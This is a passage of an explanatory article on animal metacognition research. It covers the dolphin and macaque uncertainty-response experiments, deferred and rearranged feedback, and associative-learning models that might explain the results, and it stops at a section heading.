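# Deferred and Rearranged Feedback in Animal Uncertainty-Monitoring Experiments

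## What is an uncertainty-monitoring task, and why might learned cues explain it?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A person who leaves a quiz question blank because she knows she has forgotten the answer is acting on a judgement about her own mind. Psychologists usually study metacognition in people by asking how confident they are, but animals cannot answer that question in words. Since the mid-1990s, comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have instead given animals tests of perception or memory that mix easy trials with very hard ones and include a response for declining a trial. This is called the uncertainty response, or opt-out response, and a test that includes one is an uncertainty-monitoring task.

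Some animals use the uncertainty response mostly on trials they would probably get wrong. On the metacognitive account, they are reporting a state of their own knowledge or decision process. On the associative account, they have learned through reward and penalty to give that response to certain stimuli, just as they learned every other response in the task.

### The 1995 dolphin study

The psychologist J. David Smith and five colleagues ran the founding experiment with one bottlenosed dolphin, Natua. On each trial, he heard a repeating tone and touched a paddle. "High" was correct for a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz, and "Low" was correct for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A correct answer could earn food, and an error could bring a timeout, a period when he could earn nothing. He could also decline the trial with a third response, which earned no food but made the next trial an easy one. Half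 of the trials were High, and the experimenters varied the pitch of the Low tones to find the pitch at which Natua could no longer tell them from 2,100 Hz.

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) puts the dolphin's threshold at about 2,080 Hz, very close to the High tone. He answered "Low" to tones well below the threshold, and mostly "High" to the High tone and the Low tones nearest it. He declined most often in between. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) places the peak in his declines 14 Hz below the High tone, about an eighth of a semitone. Human listeners in the same study showed a nearly identical pattern, also declining sparingly and near threshold.

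Natua's swimming also changed with the difficulty of the trial. On easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On hard ones he slowed down, wavered between paddles, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of each tone rated these behaviours, and a statistical analysis of the ratings found one strong common factor, hesitation. This factor varied with pitch in the same way as his uncertainty responses. Smith and colleagues connect this with an observation by the psychologist Edward Tolman, who in the 1920s saw rats looking and running back and forth at a choice. Tolman thought such behaviour might give behaviourists a definition of consciousness.

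The hesitation is better evidence of uncertainty monitoring than the paddle presses, since nobody trained it, but it is still weak. If training had left the "High" and "Low" responses about equally strong at 2,085 Hz, an animal would probably hesitate there whether or not it monitored its own uncertainty.

### What declining is worth

The pattern of declining is hard to interpret, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose a correct answer earns the dolphin one fish, a wrong answer brings a timeout in which he misses two fish he might have earned, and declining has a value of zero. On an easy tone that he gets right 95 percent of the time, answering gives him an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 fish, so he should answer. On a tone near threshold that he gets right 55 percent of the time, answering gives him an average of 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.35 fish, so he should decline.

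If a reward is worth *R*, a timeout is worth −*C* and declining is worth *D*, answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above (*C* + *D*) / (*R* + *C*), which is two thirds here. Any animal that maximises reward will therefore decline the hard trials, where its accuracy falls below two thirds.

The animal can do this without knowing that it is unsure. It only needs the average payoff of answering at that pitch, which it can learn from past trials. If a hundred earlier attempts brought 55 fish and 45 timeouts, the total is 55 − (2 × 45) = −35, or −0.35 per trial. An animal that judged its own uncertainty and estimated a 55 percent chance of being right would get the same average and decline the same tones.

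The threshold also moves with the payoffs. If a timeout is equivalent to losing only one fish, the break-even point drops to 50 percent. An animal can reach that by guessing between two paddles, so declining for no reward never beats answering. If each decline earns a titbit worth 0.3 fish, the break-even point rises to 65 percent. The rate of declining can thus change a good deal with no change in what the animal knows about itself.

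### Three ways to learn the response

Smith and colleagues took the associative objection seriously and applied it first to their own dolphin experiment. They distinguished three features of these experiments, each of which could let ordinary learning produce the pattern.

One such cue is the stimulus itself. Tones just under 2,100 Hz were recognisable, and Natua often classified them wrongly, which led to timeouts. After enough timeouts, both the tones and answering "High" or "Low" to them could become mildly aversive. The uncertainty response would then be a way to escape an unpleasant tone rather than an expression of doubt about it.

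Experimenters have tried to remove this cue by making the problem more abstract. In a 1997 study, monkeys saw two rectangles filled with lit pixels and judged whether the densities were the same or different. The experimenters varied the absolute densities so that no particular rectangle signalled difficulty. Two monkeys still declined most near the border between "same" and "different", and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people. In other studies, monkeys declined memory tests when their memory of an item was weak, although every item had appeared equally often in every role. Associative theorists can answer that a relation between two rectangles, or a faint memory, is itself an internal stimulus that an animal can learn to respond to. Smith and colleagues replied that if everything counts as a stimulus, even a person's conscious doubt becomes a case of stimulus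 control. This is a fair objection to using the word "stimulus" so broadly, but it does not show that a monkey could not learn from experience to decline when a memory is faint.

Such learning requires outcomes, and most experimenters supplied them through immediate feedback, a reward or penalty straight after each trial. The stimulus, response and consequence repeatedly occur close together, which is close to ideal for conditioning. Over thousands of trials, the animal can learn something like a running average of the outcomes of each response at each point on the scale. The memory tests still allowed this kind of learning, since they too gave feedback after every trial.

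The remaining feature is a direct reward for declining. The dolphin got no food for declining, though the next trial was easy, so food was probably not far off. Many later experimenters did reward declining, and Smith and colleagues cited six studies that did so. In one, orangutans got one grape for declining and two for a correct answer. In another, monkeys got ordinary pellets for declining and peanuts, which they much preferred, for a correct answer. An animal may decline simply because declining always brings a small reward.

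There is some evidence that such rewards matter. Rats that earned a small amount of food for declining did so on hard trials, while rats in a different experiment, which earned nothing for it, never learned to use the response that way. The two tasks differed, so that comparison is loose. A test of six capuchin monkeys gives stronger evidence because it compared each animal with itself. The capuchins used a "middle" response when it was rewarded for stimuli in the difficult range, but they rarely used an unrewarded uncertainty response when it was the only alternative for the same stimuli. In a 2006 study, however, rhesus macaques had to judge whether an array of dots was more or less numerous than a learned standard, and they declined the close calls even though declining only ended the trial and started the next. So direct reward cannot be the whole explanation, at least for macaques.

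### Morgan's Canon

When two accounts fit the same behaviour, comparative psychologists traditionally choose between them using Morgan's Canon. This rule, named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is to explain an animal's behaviour at the lowest psychological level that is sufficient. The associative account assumes only that dolphins, monkeys and rats learn from reward and penalty, which everyone already accepts. The metacognitive account also assumes that they can monitor their own knowledge. That is perhaps a large addition, since researchers link this capacity in humans to self-awareness and consciousness, and Smith and colleagues wrote that the Canon had seldom had an easier target. Under the Canon, the associative account is therefore preferred unless someone finds behaviour that learned cues cannot explain.

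The Canon assigns the burden of proof but provides no evidence about what was going on in Natua's head. By 2019, Smith and colleagues were arguing that researchers sometimes apply associative explanations too easily, without asking what the task requires of a mind. The Canon favors the simpler account only if that account fits the results, and for more than a decade after the dolphin study nobody seems to have checked this systematically.

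### The 2008 formal models

Smith and three colleagues ran the check in 2008 on a set of tasks that included one of their own. In that task, a monkey sees a box of lit pixels and judges it "Sparse" or "Dense". The simulated version had 41 levels of density, with the boundary at Level 21. Perception is noisy, so a box at Level 20 might look like Level 15 on one trial and Level 26 on the next. The simulated observer has access only to how dense the box looks, not to its true level.

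They first built an observer that produced the pattern experimenters had been taking as a sign of metacognition. It answered "Sparse" to impressions up to Level 16 and "Dense" to impressions from Level 26 up, and declined everything in between. They then built a second observer using only reinforcement history and tried to make it produce the same pattern.

A graph can represent the second observer's behavior. The horizontal axis is the observer's impression, from very sparse to very dense. A curve shows how strongly the observer is drawn to the better of its two answers. The curve is high at both ends, where past answers were nearly always right, and dips in the middle, where many were wrong. A flat line near the bottom shows the pull of the uncertainty response, which is weak but constant because its consequence never changes. On each trial the observer makes whichever response has the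 stronger pull, so it declines where the curve dips below the line.

The height of the curve was *e* raised to the power −*s* × (past error rate), where *s* sets how steeply errors weaken a response. The best fit had *s* at 0.104 (with the error rate in percent) and the flat line at 0.095. Those settings give the following strengths.

| Past error rate at this impression | Pull of the better answer | Pull of declining | Response |
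|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.095 | answers |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.095 | answers |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.095 | answers |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.095 | declines |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.095 | declines |

The lines cross at an error rate of about 23 percent. These values are first-order, meaning that they attach only to impressions of the box, not to the observer's own state of knowledge. Yet the associative observer's response rates differed from the target's by an average of only 0.2 percentage points across 120 rates (three responses at 40 levels, excluding the boundary). Two runs of the original observer differed by 0.3 points, so the associative version matched the target about as closely as a second run of the target did. The target was also simulated, and real monkeys' responses are messier, but its shape was typical of the animals' results.

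A companion model covered direct reward and fitted equally well. It used a task in which rats judge durations as short or long. In the model, the tendency to choose each answer weakened as durations got further from the clearest example of that category, and a constant reward for declining produced the flat line.

The models also showed that an animal could be more accurate on trials it chose to take than on forced trials, where it had to answer, just by declining stimuli that looked middling. Some experimenters had found this difference, and the comparison had looked like a safeguard because it suggested that the animal knew its own chances of being right. Suppose an observer misperceives every duration by exactly 10 levels, up or down with equal probability, on a scale where durations below Level 36 are short. It gets 500 trials each at Levels 20, 30, 42 and 52. When forced to answer, it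 is right about 75 percent of the time, because half of the Level 30s look like 40 and half of the Level 42s look like 32. If it can decline whatever looks to be between 31 and 41, it declines exactly those trials and gets all the others right. It doesn't know in which direction its perception erred on any trial, but middling impressions are the ones most likely to have come from the wrong side of the boundary.

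Smith and colleagues later objected that the associative reading of the dolphin study needs a stimulus that could not exist, because Natua's declines peaked so close to the High tone that he could hardly have heard a separate third kind of pitch there and learned a response to it. This would count against a learner that sorts tones into three classes, but the 2008 observer has only a curve that dips, with no third class. Their other objection is stronger. Equations of this type would fit a person who was consciously and obviously unsure just as well, so a good fit cannot show that the animal was merely conditioned, and the curve of declines alone cannot decide between the two accounts.

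An experimenter can, however, interfere with the information the model depends on. The curve dips because the observer has a record of which impressions went with errors, and immediate feedback lets an animal build that record trial by trial. In a 2006 experiment with monkeys, Smith's group had already tried to prevent this by withholding all feedback until the end of a block and then delivering it out of order.

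## What did the first deferred-feedback experiment find?

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) tested people and two rhesus macaques on a task that gave feedback only at the end of a block of trials. The people and one of the monkeys still used the uncertainty response on trials they found hard to classify. That monkey also called many sparse boxes dense, so the boxes he got wrong most often were not the ones on which his answers were most evenly split. This let the experimenters check which of the two kinds he declined.

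### The task

The monkeys did the Sparse-Dense task that the 2008 models later simulated. They used a joystick to move a cursor to "S" for sparse, "D" for dense, or a "?" at the bottom of the screen to decline. The densities fell into 26 bins, and the correct response was "S" for Bins 1 to 13 and "D" for Bins 14 to 26.

Crystal and Foote, two psychologists who had run an uncertainty-monitoring experiment with rats, describe the payoffs in their critique *Metacognition in animals* (2009). A correct answer earned food, an error brought a 20-second timeout with a buzzer, and declining brought neither. The monkey received these consequences only after finishing a block of four trials, with all the rewards first and then all the timeouts.

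Suppose that in one block the monkey correctly calls a very sparse box sparse, wrongly calls a Bin 12 box dense, correctly calls a very dense box dense, and declines a Bin 13 box. He then gets two rewards and one timeout. Two correct answers, one error and one decline can occur in 12 orders, all followed by the same feedback. The timeout comes two trials and two rewards after the error that caused it. If the monkey linked it to his most recent response, he would learn to avoid declining, which is the opposite of what the associative account requires.

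This arrangement gave the monkeys far less information than a monkey gets when each outcome directly follows its response. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues wrote that it left the monkeys no way to associate outcomes with particular boxes or responses. That is a little too strong, because the number of timeouts still showed how many answers in the block were wrong.

### New density ranges

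Deferring the feedback would have achieved little on its own, because the monkeys began with blocks of only one trial, which gave them immediate feedback. An animal could have learned during that period which densities led to errors, then kept using that knowledge after the blocks became longer.

The experimenters therefore moved the monkeys to new ranges of density and collected the critical data there. A monkey that had learned to divide a range of very sparse boxes might now have to divide one in which every box was fairly dense. His old record would be of little use, since densities that had been hard might now be easy or might not appear at all.

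He needed some way to learn what counted as sparse and dense in each new range. At the start of each new task, the experimenters gave him brief periods of immediate feedback, but only on the easiest boxes, at the two extremes. He saw difficult boxes in a new range only under deferred, rearranged feedback.

This limits what he could have learned from the immediate feedback. He would have got nearly all of the extreme boxes right, so the feedback was mostly food, and he could not have learned directly from it that middling boxes led to timeouts. But he could have learned to answer "S" at one end and "D" at the other, and that learning can be part of an associative account.

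### The people and the other monkey

The human participants' uncertainty responses did not depend on feedback. This is unsurprising, since a student can skip a hard exam question long before seeing a grade. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that subjects known to feel unsure can produce the expected pattern under these conditions, though it cannot establish that a monkey with the same pattern also felt unsure.

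Smith and colleagues' review gives figures only for the monkey that succeeded, so less is known about the one that failed. According to Crystal and Foote, the monkeys' "S" and "D" responses followed the density of the boxes, but only one monkey's declines peaked near the middle of the range. The other monkey apparently learned to tell sparse boxes from dense ones but did not learn, or did not bother, to decline the difficult trials.

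His failure is weak evidence that he could not monitor his uncertainty. Under deferred feedback, declining a hard trial means one fewer timeout at the end of the block, and he might easily not notice that benefit. An animal could know that it was unsure and still see no reason to press "?".

### Where the successful monkey's declines fell

The experimenters first plotted, for each bin, how often the successful monkey declined and how often he was right when he answered. He was right on 95 percent of the Bin 6 boxes he answered but only 24 percent of the Bin 13 boxes he answered. Yet he declined boxes in these two bins equally often.

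The monkey's score of 24 percent in Bin 13 is much worse than the 50 percent that guessing would give, so he was not answering at random. He usually called those boxes dense, although Bin 13 was the last of the sparse bins.

A plot of his "S" and "D" responses shows where this came from. The two curves crossed at Bin 9, his subjective breakpoint, where he was equally likely to give either answer. The true boundary was well above that, between Bins 13 and 14. He therefore leaned towards "D" in Bins 10 to 13, where "S" was correct, as well as from Bin 14 upwards, where "D" was correct. If he was at least as likely to call a Bin 14 box dense as a Bin 13 box, his accuracy must have jumped from 24 percent in Bin 13 to at least 76 percent in Bin 14, although the two bins looked almost alike.

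The experimenters then plotted his rate of declining against his accuracy across all the bins and found essentially no relationship. Finally, they plotted it against distance from Bin 9, counting Bins 8 and 10 as one step away, Bins 7 and 11 as two, and so on. He clearly declined less as the boxes got further from his breakpoint, and the decrease was about equal on both sides.

| | Bin 6 | Bin 13 |
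|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Sparse | Sparse |
| His usual answer | Sparse | Dense |
| Accuracy when he answered | 95% | 24% |
| Distance from his breakpoint | 3 bins | 4 bins |
| Rate of declining | Equal to Bin 13 | Equal to Bin 6 |

### Why a record of rewards predicts something else

In the payoffs invented for the dolphin example, a correct answer is worth 1, a timeout is worth −2, and declining is worth 0. With these payoffs, a learner with a good record of its rewards should have answered at Bin 6, where answering as accurately as the monkey did brings an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. It should have declined at Bin 13, where answering brings an average of 0.24 × 1 − 0.76 × 2 = −1.28. Answering is worth less at Bin 13 than at Bin 6 for any payoffs that make food better than a timeout.

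The associative observer from the 2008 models gives the same result. With its best settings, declining has a pull of 0.095. Answering has a pull of about 0.59 when the past error rate is 5 percent and about 0.0004 when it is 76 percent, so the observer would answer the first kind of box and decline the second.

A learner could do better still at Bin 13 by changing its answers. Calling those boxes sparse 76 percent of the time and dense 24 percent would bring an average of 0.28, more than it would get by declining. The monkey did not make this correction either, which suggests that the deferred feedback had hidden from him which answers were causing the timeouts.

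Perceptual noise would blur neighbouring bins together in any record the monkey kept, reducing the contrast between Bin 6 and Bin 13. It would not centre the declines on Bin 9, because most of the errors lay between Bin 9 and the true boundary. When Smith's group fitted the 2008 observer to this monkey, allowing for noise and for his shifted breakpoint, its predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for the simulated data. Some of the difference arose because real animals are more variable than simulated ones, but it was mainly because the monkey's declines were not where the observer predicted.

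So he was probably not declining boxes because boxes of that density had led to timeouts. This is the experiment's main finding, and it depended on his bias. If his breakpoint had been at the true boundary, his answers would have been most evenly split at the densities where he made the most errors, and the two accounts would have predicted the same declines.

The reason for his bias is unclear. He may have carried over part of a standard from an earlier, sparser range, so that boxes in the new range looked dense to him. Immediate feedback would probably have corrected this, so deferring feedback may have helped preserve the bias that made the test informative.

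### What an associative account can still use

Smith and colleagues described the equal declines at Bins 6 and 13 as contrary to all associative interpretations. They do contradict any interpretation in which the animal declines whatever has been poorly rewarded, but an associative learner does not need a record of errors in the middle of the range.

Suppose the brief immediate feedback at the extremes created a pull towards "S" and a pull towards "D", each fading with distance from its own end of the range, as in the 2008 model of rats judging durations. If the pull towards "D" reached further, the two would be equally strong at a point below the true boundary, perhaps at Bin 9. With a weak, constant pull towards "?" as well, declines would peak at that subjective breakpoint and fall off on both sides, as the monkey's did.

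Crystal and Foote offer a similar explanation. They called the deferred-feedback method highly innovative but argued that it hides the feedback without removing the response strengths for "S" and "D". A monkey that answers easy boxes more accurately than hard ones has evidently learned such strengths somehow.

Crystal and Foote trace the monkeys' constant tendency to choose "?" to their earlier training. The monkeys had learned to move a joystick so that a cursor touched shapes on a screen, and had received food for doing it. In other experiments by the research group that ran this one, declining had brought a hint or a guaranteed win on the next trial. Crystal and Foote suggest that a history of rewards for moving the joystick down could leave a monkey with a slight tendency to do it again, even when it no longer earned anything.

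Smith's group objected in 2008 to a lopsided associative model of this general kind because someone would still have to explain why the monkey had learned one side of the range better than the other, especially when this led to timeouts. The objection is reasonable, but the metacognitive account does not explain the bias either, so both accounts have to take the breakpoint as given. Even if an animal knows when it is unsure, there must be some reason it is unsure at Bin 9 and fairly confident, wrongly, at Bin 13.

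The monkey that failed provides a better argument against Crystal and Foote. By their own description, both monkeys had been rewarded for using the joystick and had learned to tell sparse boxes from dense ones. If that were enough, both should have declined the boxes near the middle, but only one did. This argument is not decisive, because the pull towards "?" might have been too weak in the other monkey. However, a model that can fit either result by assuming a strong or weak pull does not predict very much.

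The symmetry around Bin 9 also does not show that the monkey was monitoring his uncertainty. A monkey could sort boxes into sparse, middling and dense, and press "?" for the middling ones with no sense of doubt. If his perceptual errors were equally likely in either direction, his "S" and "D" curves would cross in the centre of the middling group, and his declines would be symmetrical around that point. The breakpoint analysis therefore shows only that the declines followed the monkey's own division of the range instead of the reward schedule. However, it is hard to see why he would form a middling category when nothing rewarded him for it.

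### How much one monkey can show

The experiment supports the claim that at least one macaque can do this. Smith and colleagues call the cases in which animals went beyond basic associative mechanisms "existence proofs". One animal is enough to support such a claim if its data are good. Across 26 bins, the macaque's rate of declining trials rose towards one point and fell on both sides of it, a pattern that is unlikely to be an accident.

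The result is very weak evidence about macaques in general. With one success in two attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of macaques that would succeed runs from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The explanation also depends on one animal's habits. If another monkey had been biased in the opposite direction and had also declined around his own breakpoint, the pattern would be much harder to attribute to an oddity in how this one learned the task.

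Later summaries have tended to omit this qualification. Smith and colleagues cited this experiment in 2019 when they wrote that animals use uncertainty responses effectively even without immediate reinforcement, but they did not mention the failure. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) treats deferred feedback as one of several controls, along with tests of memory and tests of whether the response carries over to new tasks. It reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain what primates do in these experiments. That consensus appropriately rests on the whole group of studies, since the 2006 experiment could not support it alone.

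### The numerosity experiment

The same group also addressed a different cue, the reward for declining a trial. In *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) monitor uncertainty during numerosity judgments*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2006) showed two macaques between one and nine dots to compare with a centre value. This value ranged from 3 to 7 across sessions and never appeared as a trial. After a monkey had learned a centre value, the experimenters added the "?" response, which earned no reward and only brought the next randomly chosen trial.

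The monkeys made most errors on the numbers next to the centre value, and they declined those most often too. Because the centre value changed, no particular number of dots was always hard. Four dots was hard to classify when the centre was 3 or 5 and much easier when it was 7. The experimenters also varied the arrangement of the dots, and a second experiment showed that the monkeys were responding to number, not surface area.

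This removes any direct reward for declining within the task, but the monkeys still received feedback after every trial, so they could find out which numbers led to errors while learning each new centre value. The experiment therefore complements the deferred-feedback one but does not solve the same problem.

Crystal and Foote also questioned whether declining was unrewarded. An error led to a 20-second timeout, so skipping a likely error brought the next food sooner. They simulated an animal with a constant pull towards "?" and varied the strength of that pull. The animal earned the most food per minute when the pull was intermediate, because with no pull it never declined and had many timeouts, and with a very strong pull it declined nearly every trial and earned almost nothing.

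Smith and colleagues replied to this type of argument that declining speeds up food only if the animal does it selectively. An animal that declined every trial would never eat, and one that declined easy trials would delay food it was almost certain to get. They argued that the animal therefore needs some way to monitor difficulty before it can benefit from the saved time. Declining does have to be selective, but in the simulation the selectivity comes from the weakened pulls of "more" and "fewer" near the centre value. Smith and colleagues would have to show either that responding to those weakened pulls already counts as monitoring or that the monkeys were doing something else.

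The numerosity result may also help explain why one monkey failed with deferred feedback. Crystal and Foote list the deferred-feedback experiment as part of the numerosity monkeys' earlier experience, which suggests the same two animals took part in both. If so, the monkey that did not decline hard boxes when feedback came after each block of four trials did decline hard numbers when feedback came after every trial. He was therefore able to use the decline response, but perhaps only when he could see what he avoided by using it.

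## Did monkeys carry the uncertainty response into new tasks without trial-by-trial feedback?

They did, though it is less clear what they carried over. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave people and monkeys a series of different kinds of uncertainty-monitoring tasks, with feedback on the new tasks only as a summary after each block of trials. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. Two of the experimenters, Smith and Michael Beran, had also run the 2006 experiment and designed this one to fill a gap it had left.

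### From density to lines and ellipses

In the 2006 experiment, every new task was another Sparse-Dense task, so a monkey was still judging density even if all the boxes were denser than before. Smith and colleagues described a follow-up, then awaiting publication, in which a monkey trained on density might later have to judge whether a line was shorter or longer, or an ellipse rounded or flattened.

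A monkey that has spent months sorting boxes by how many pixels are lit could sort lines the same way without noticing their length. If every line is 2 pixels thick, a line 100 pixels long lights 200 pixels and a line 150 pixels long lights 300. Smith and colleagues said that some of the new tasks could not be solved by illumination or density. This is possible with ellipses, for example, if their areas match. An ellipse 60 pixels wide and 60 high has the same area as one 90 wide and 40 high, because 60 × 60 and 90 × 40 both equal 3,600, so a monkey could not use the number of lit pixels to tell which is flatter.

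### When the monkeys first met difficult trials

The experimenters deferred and rearranged the feedback as in 2006, and declining again earned no food.

Descriptions of the experiment differ on which trials had deferred feedback. According to Couchman and colleagues' abstract, the animals received no trial-by-trial reinforcement when they transferred between tasks. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012), who went on to simulate the results with a simple reinforcement learner, makes the narrower claim that the animals experienced the *most difficult* trials only under deferred feedback, so they may have received immediate feedback on easier trials. The 2006 monkey did receive immediate feedback on the easiest boxes, at the two ends of each new range.

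The narrower version is safer to rely on, and it is enough to rule out the simplest associative explanation, that a monkey declines a line of a certain length because answering it has repeatedly led straight to a timeout. It does not rule out an explanation like Crystal and Foote's, which starts from the two main responses that a monkey learns on the easy trials.

### Why a new range of densities was not enough

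What a monkey learned from earlier timeouts is less useful when it moves to a new range of densities, but it may still help. The old and new ranges may overlap. Even if they do not, the monkey may have learned a relative rule, such as that boxes about halfway between the sparsest and the densest often lead to timeouts. It could apply that rule to any range of densities, and deferring the feedback would not prevent this because the monkey would already have learned the rule.

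In the 2006 study, the successful monkey's declines centred on Bin 9 of 26, well below halfway, which is some evidence against a literal version of this objection. But he could have misjudged the middle, so a looser version still applies.

This explanation is much harder to sustain when the task changes from density to lines, because the 2008 observer's record of past errors has no entries for lines. If the observer treats all lines alike, it will decline all of them or none of them, and neither matches what the monkeys did. To decline the difficult lines selectively, it must either build a new record for lines or carry over something from the density task that is not specific to density. Smith and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' monitoring went beyond low-level associations, because associations learned in one task would not be useful in the next.

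That is right about associations with particular stimuli, but a monkey could have brought other things to the new task, and some of those might also be associations.

### What a monkey could bring with it

Researchers often describe performance in these tasks with signal-detection models, which place the animal's impressions along a line and divide the line with two cut-offs. The outer regions are for the two main answers, and the middle region is for declining. In the density simulation, the cut-offs were at about Levels 16 and 26. Those density levels don't apply to ellipses, so an animal in a new task has to place both cut-offs again. Smith and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how an animal, or a person, does this.

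An animal that monitors its uncertainty could carry the response into a new task by remembering one number, how sure it needs to be. Suppose its impressions scatter around the true value in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and before each trial all the values in a wide range are equally likely. When its impression is a distance *d* from the boundary, its chance of being right is Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below that point. If declining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds, as in the dolphin example, the animal should decline when *d*/σ is below about 0.43. The same rule gives a cut-off of about 2 density levels from the boundary when σ is 5 levels, and about 3.4 pixels of line length when σ is 8 pixels.

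The metacognitive account predicts this kind of transfer, and feedback could still have played a part in it. A monkey could learn from reward and penalty in its first task that the uncertainty response is a good choice when it feels unsure. It could then apply what it had learned the first time it saw a difficult ellipse.

The associative account also has a parameter that can carry over to a new task, because the 2008 observer's constant pull towards declining belongs to the response and not to any density. The tasks necessarily shared the uncertainty response, the basic choice between two answers and a decline, and the schedule of food for correct answers and timeouts for errors. If the icon for declining looks the same and sits in the same place, any habit of moving the cursor there carries over too. The monkey then needs new response strengths only for "short" and "long", which it could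 learn from the easy lines.

Suppose line lengths run from 0 to 100, and the monkey has learned to answer "short" at 0 and "long" at 100. Each of these responses has a strength of 1 at its own end of the scale and *e* to the power −(distance / *w*) elsewhere, where a larger *w* means that learning spreads further. Declining has a strength of 0.095, as in the density simulation. The monkey makes whichever response is strongest.

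| Spread of learning (*w*) | Lines the monkey declines |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 24 to 76 |
| 15 | About 35 to 65 |
| 20 | About 47 to 53 |
| 25 | None |

So this monkey can decline only the middling lines, even though none of them has ever led to a timeout and the monkey has no estimate of its own uncertainty. The same arithmetic would work for ellipses because it doesn't depend on what the scale measures.

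The example also shows that, when the task changes, the associative account needs an extra assumption that the metacognitive account does not. With a fixed pull towards declining, a fairly small change in *w* takes the monkey from declining half the range to declining none of it. In a single task, a critic can pick whatever value fits. Across density, length and shape, the same pull has to produce sensible declining each time, so the critic must assume that learning spreads over a similar share of the range in each task. This is plausible, because experimenters tend to choose ranges that run from very easy to nearly impossible, and an animal may well generalise more widely between stimuli it finds hard to tell apart.

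### Could it have been a rule about the middle?

A monkey might also have learned a more abstract rule in the density task, which was to make the third response to anything in the middle. It could then apply that rule to lines and ellipses without feeling any doubt. Macaques can make abstract judgements, as they did when they compared pairs of rectangles.

After capuchins used a rewarded "middle" response but not an unrewarded uncertainty response, the experimenters made declining more attractive. They raised the timeout to 90 seconds, so one error could take up the time of 30 correctly answered trials, which lasted about 3 seconds each. They also removed the easiest boxes, so that a capuchin could no longer get plenty of food without declining. If all 30 lost trials would have brought food, and declining takes about as long as answering, a capuchin should answer only when its chance of being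 right is above 30/31, or about 97 percent.

Five of the six monkeys still almost never used the uncertainty response. The sixth began to use it. Smith and colleagues suggested that he had switched between the "middle" task and the uncertainty task so often that he came to treat the two responses as interchangeable.

If they are right about him, an animal can carry a rule about middling stimuli over to the uncertainty response, which is a problem for anyone who takes transfer alone as a sign of metacognition. His case differs from that of the macaques, though, because he had earned food for the "middle" response, while declining earned the macaques nothing. The other five capuchins are a problem for the critics, because they could classify middling boxes and had a very strong reason to avoid errors, yet still did not decline. If an animal needs only some attraction to the third response to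 start declining, critics have to explain why these five lacked it.

The species difference seems to extend beyond this task. Hampton (2019) notes that capuchins are much less likely than rhesus macaques to behave metacognitively in the same situations. Capuchins could be poor at monitoring their uncertainty. They could also be more willing to gamble, or slower to discover what an unrewarded response is good for, in which case their failure reveals less about what the macaques were doing.

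### Transfer or fresh learning

Smith and colleagues credited the monkeys with some capacity for "self-learning and self-instruction" under delayed reinforcement, and with constructing regions of uncertainty when no immediate feedback was available. Constructing such a region may take a monkey some time, whereas "transfer" can suggest that the monkeys declined the right trials as soon as they saw a new task.

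Declining the difficult ellipses early is better evidence of transfer than declining them late. In the first few blocks, the monkeys have had hardly any feedback about those ellipses, so feedback cannot explain much of this pattern. If the pattern appears only after many blocks, they could have learned it partly from the summaries, since a block with several difficult trials tends to end with more timeouts than a block of easy ones. That would still be impressive, but more as learning from poor information than as transfer.

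The human results cannot show which of these happened in the monkeys, because people already know what skipping a question is for. A person who skips a difficult question in a geography test needs no training to skip one in a history test. Nobody explained the uncertainty response to the monkeys, so they had to work out its purpose themselves.

### What the experimenters claimed

Couchman and colleagues wrote that the monkeys' uncertainty responses "could represent" a higher-level process of monitoring decisions. Le Pelley describes their position more strongly, as an argument that the results rule out accounts based on low-level associative learning. Smith and colleagues had come close to that claim in 2009, when they argued that Morgan's Canon should stop favouring the low-level interpretation once an animal's decisions were no longer tied to the reinforcement schedule. That argument holds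 only if no associative learner could have produced the decisions. A change of task rules out learners that store a value for each stimulus, but not learners that carry a tendency to decline trials from one task to the next.

The experimenters also questioned the role of reinforcement in learning generally. Reinforcement is supposed to bind a response to a stimulus, but the monkeys had performed well without it after each trial. This conclusion seems too quick, because the monkeys still worked for food and each summary still depended on what they had done in the block. The experiment casts doubt only on whether each outcome has to follow its own response closely.

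Smith and colleagues had reservations about removing feedback at all. Outside a laboratory, errors, punishment and uncertainty usually occur together, and an animal learns the limits of its knowledge partly from its mistakes. They considered this learning a real part of metacognition, which the deferred-feedback method leaves out.

Couchman and colleagues claimed little about consciousness, writing that the monitoring process "need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness". A monkey can decline a difficult ellipse without thinking of itself as the one who is unsure. It needs some signal that neither answer is clearly better, and a way to use that signal to choose a third response.

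## What can a learner still extract from deferred and rearranged feedback?

In principle, a learner can still find out which stimuli are hard, but it needs roughly four times as many trials as with immediate feedback and must remember the whole block until the feedback arrives. Smith and colleagues' claim that the monkeys could not link outcomes to boxes is therefore true of some learners but not others.

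Deferred and rearranged feedback makes it hard for a learner to work out which earlier stimulus or response an outcome belongs to. This is called the credit assignment problem. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, describes it as arising when outcomes are delayed and only a few of many cues or choices affect the result. With immediate feedback, a monkey can attribute a timeout to his last response. If he answers four trials and then gets three rewards and a timeout, any of the four answers could have caused the timeout.

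### Crediting every stimulus with the block's average

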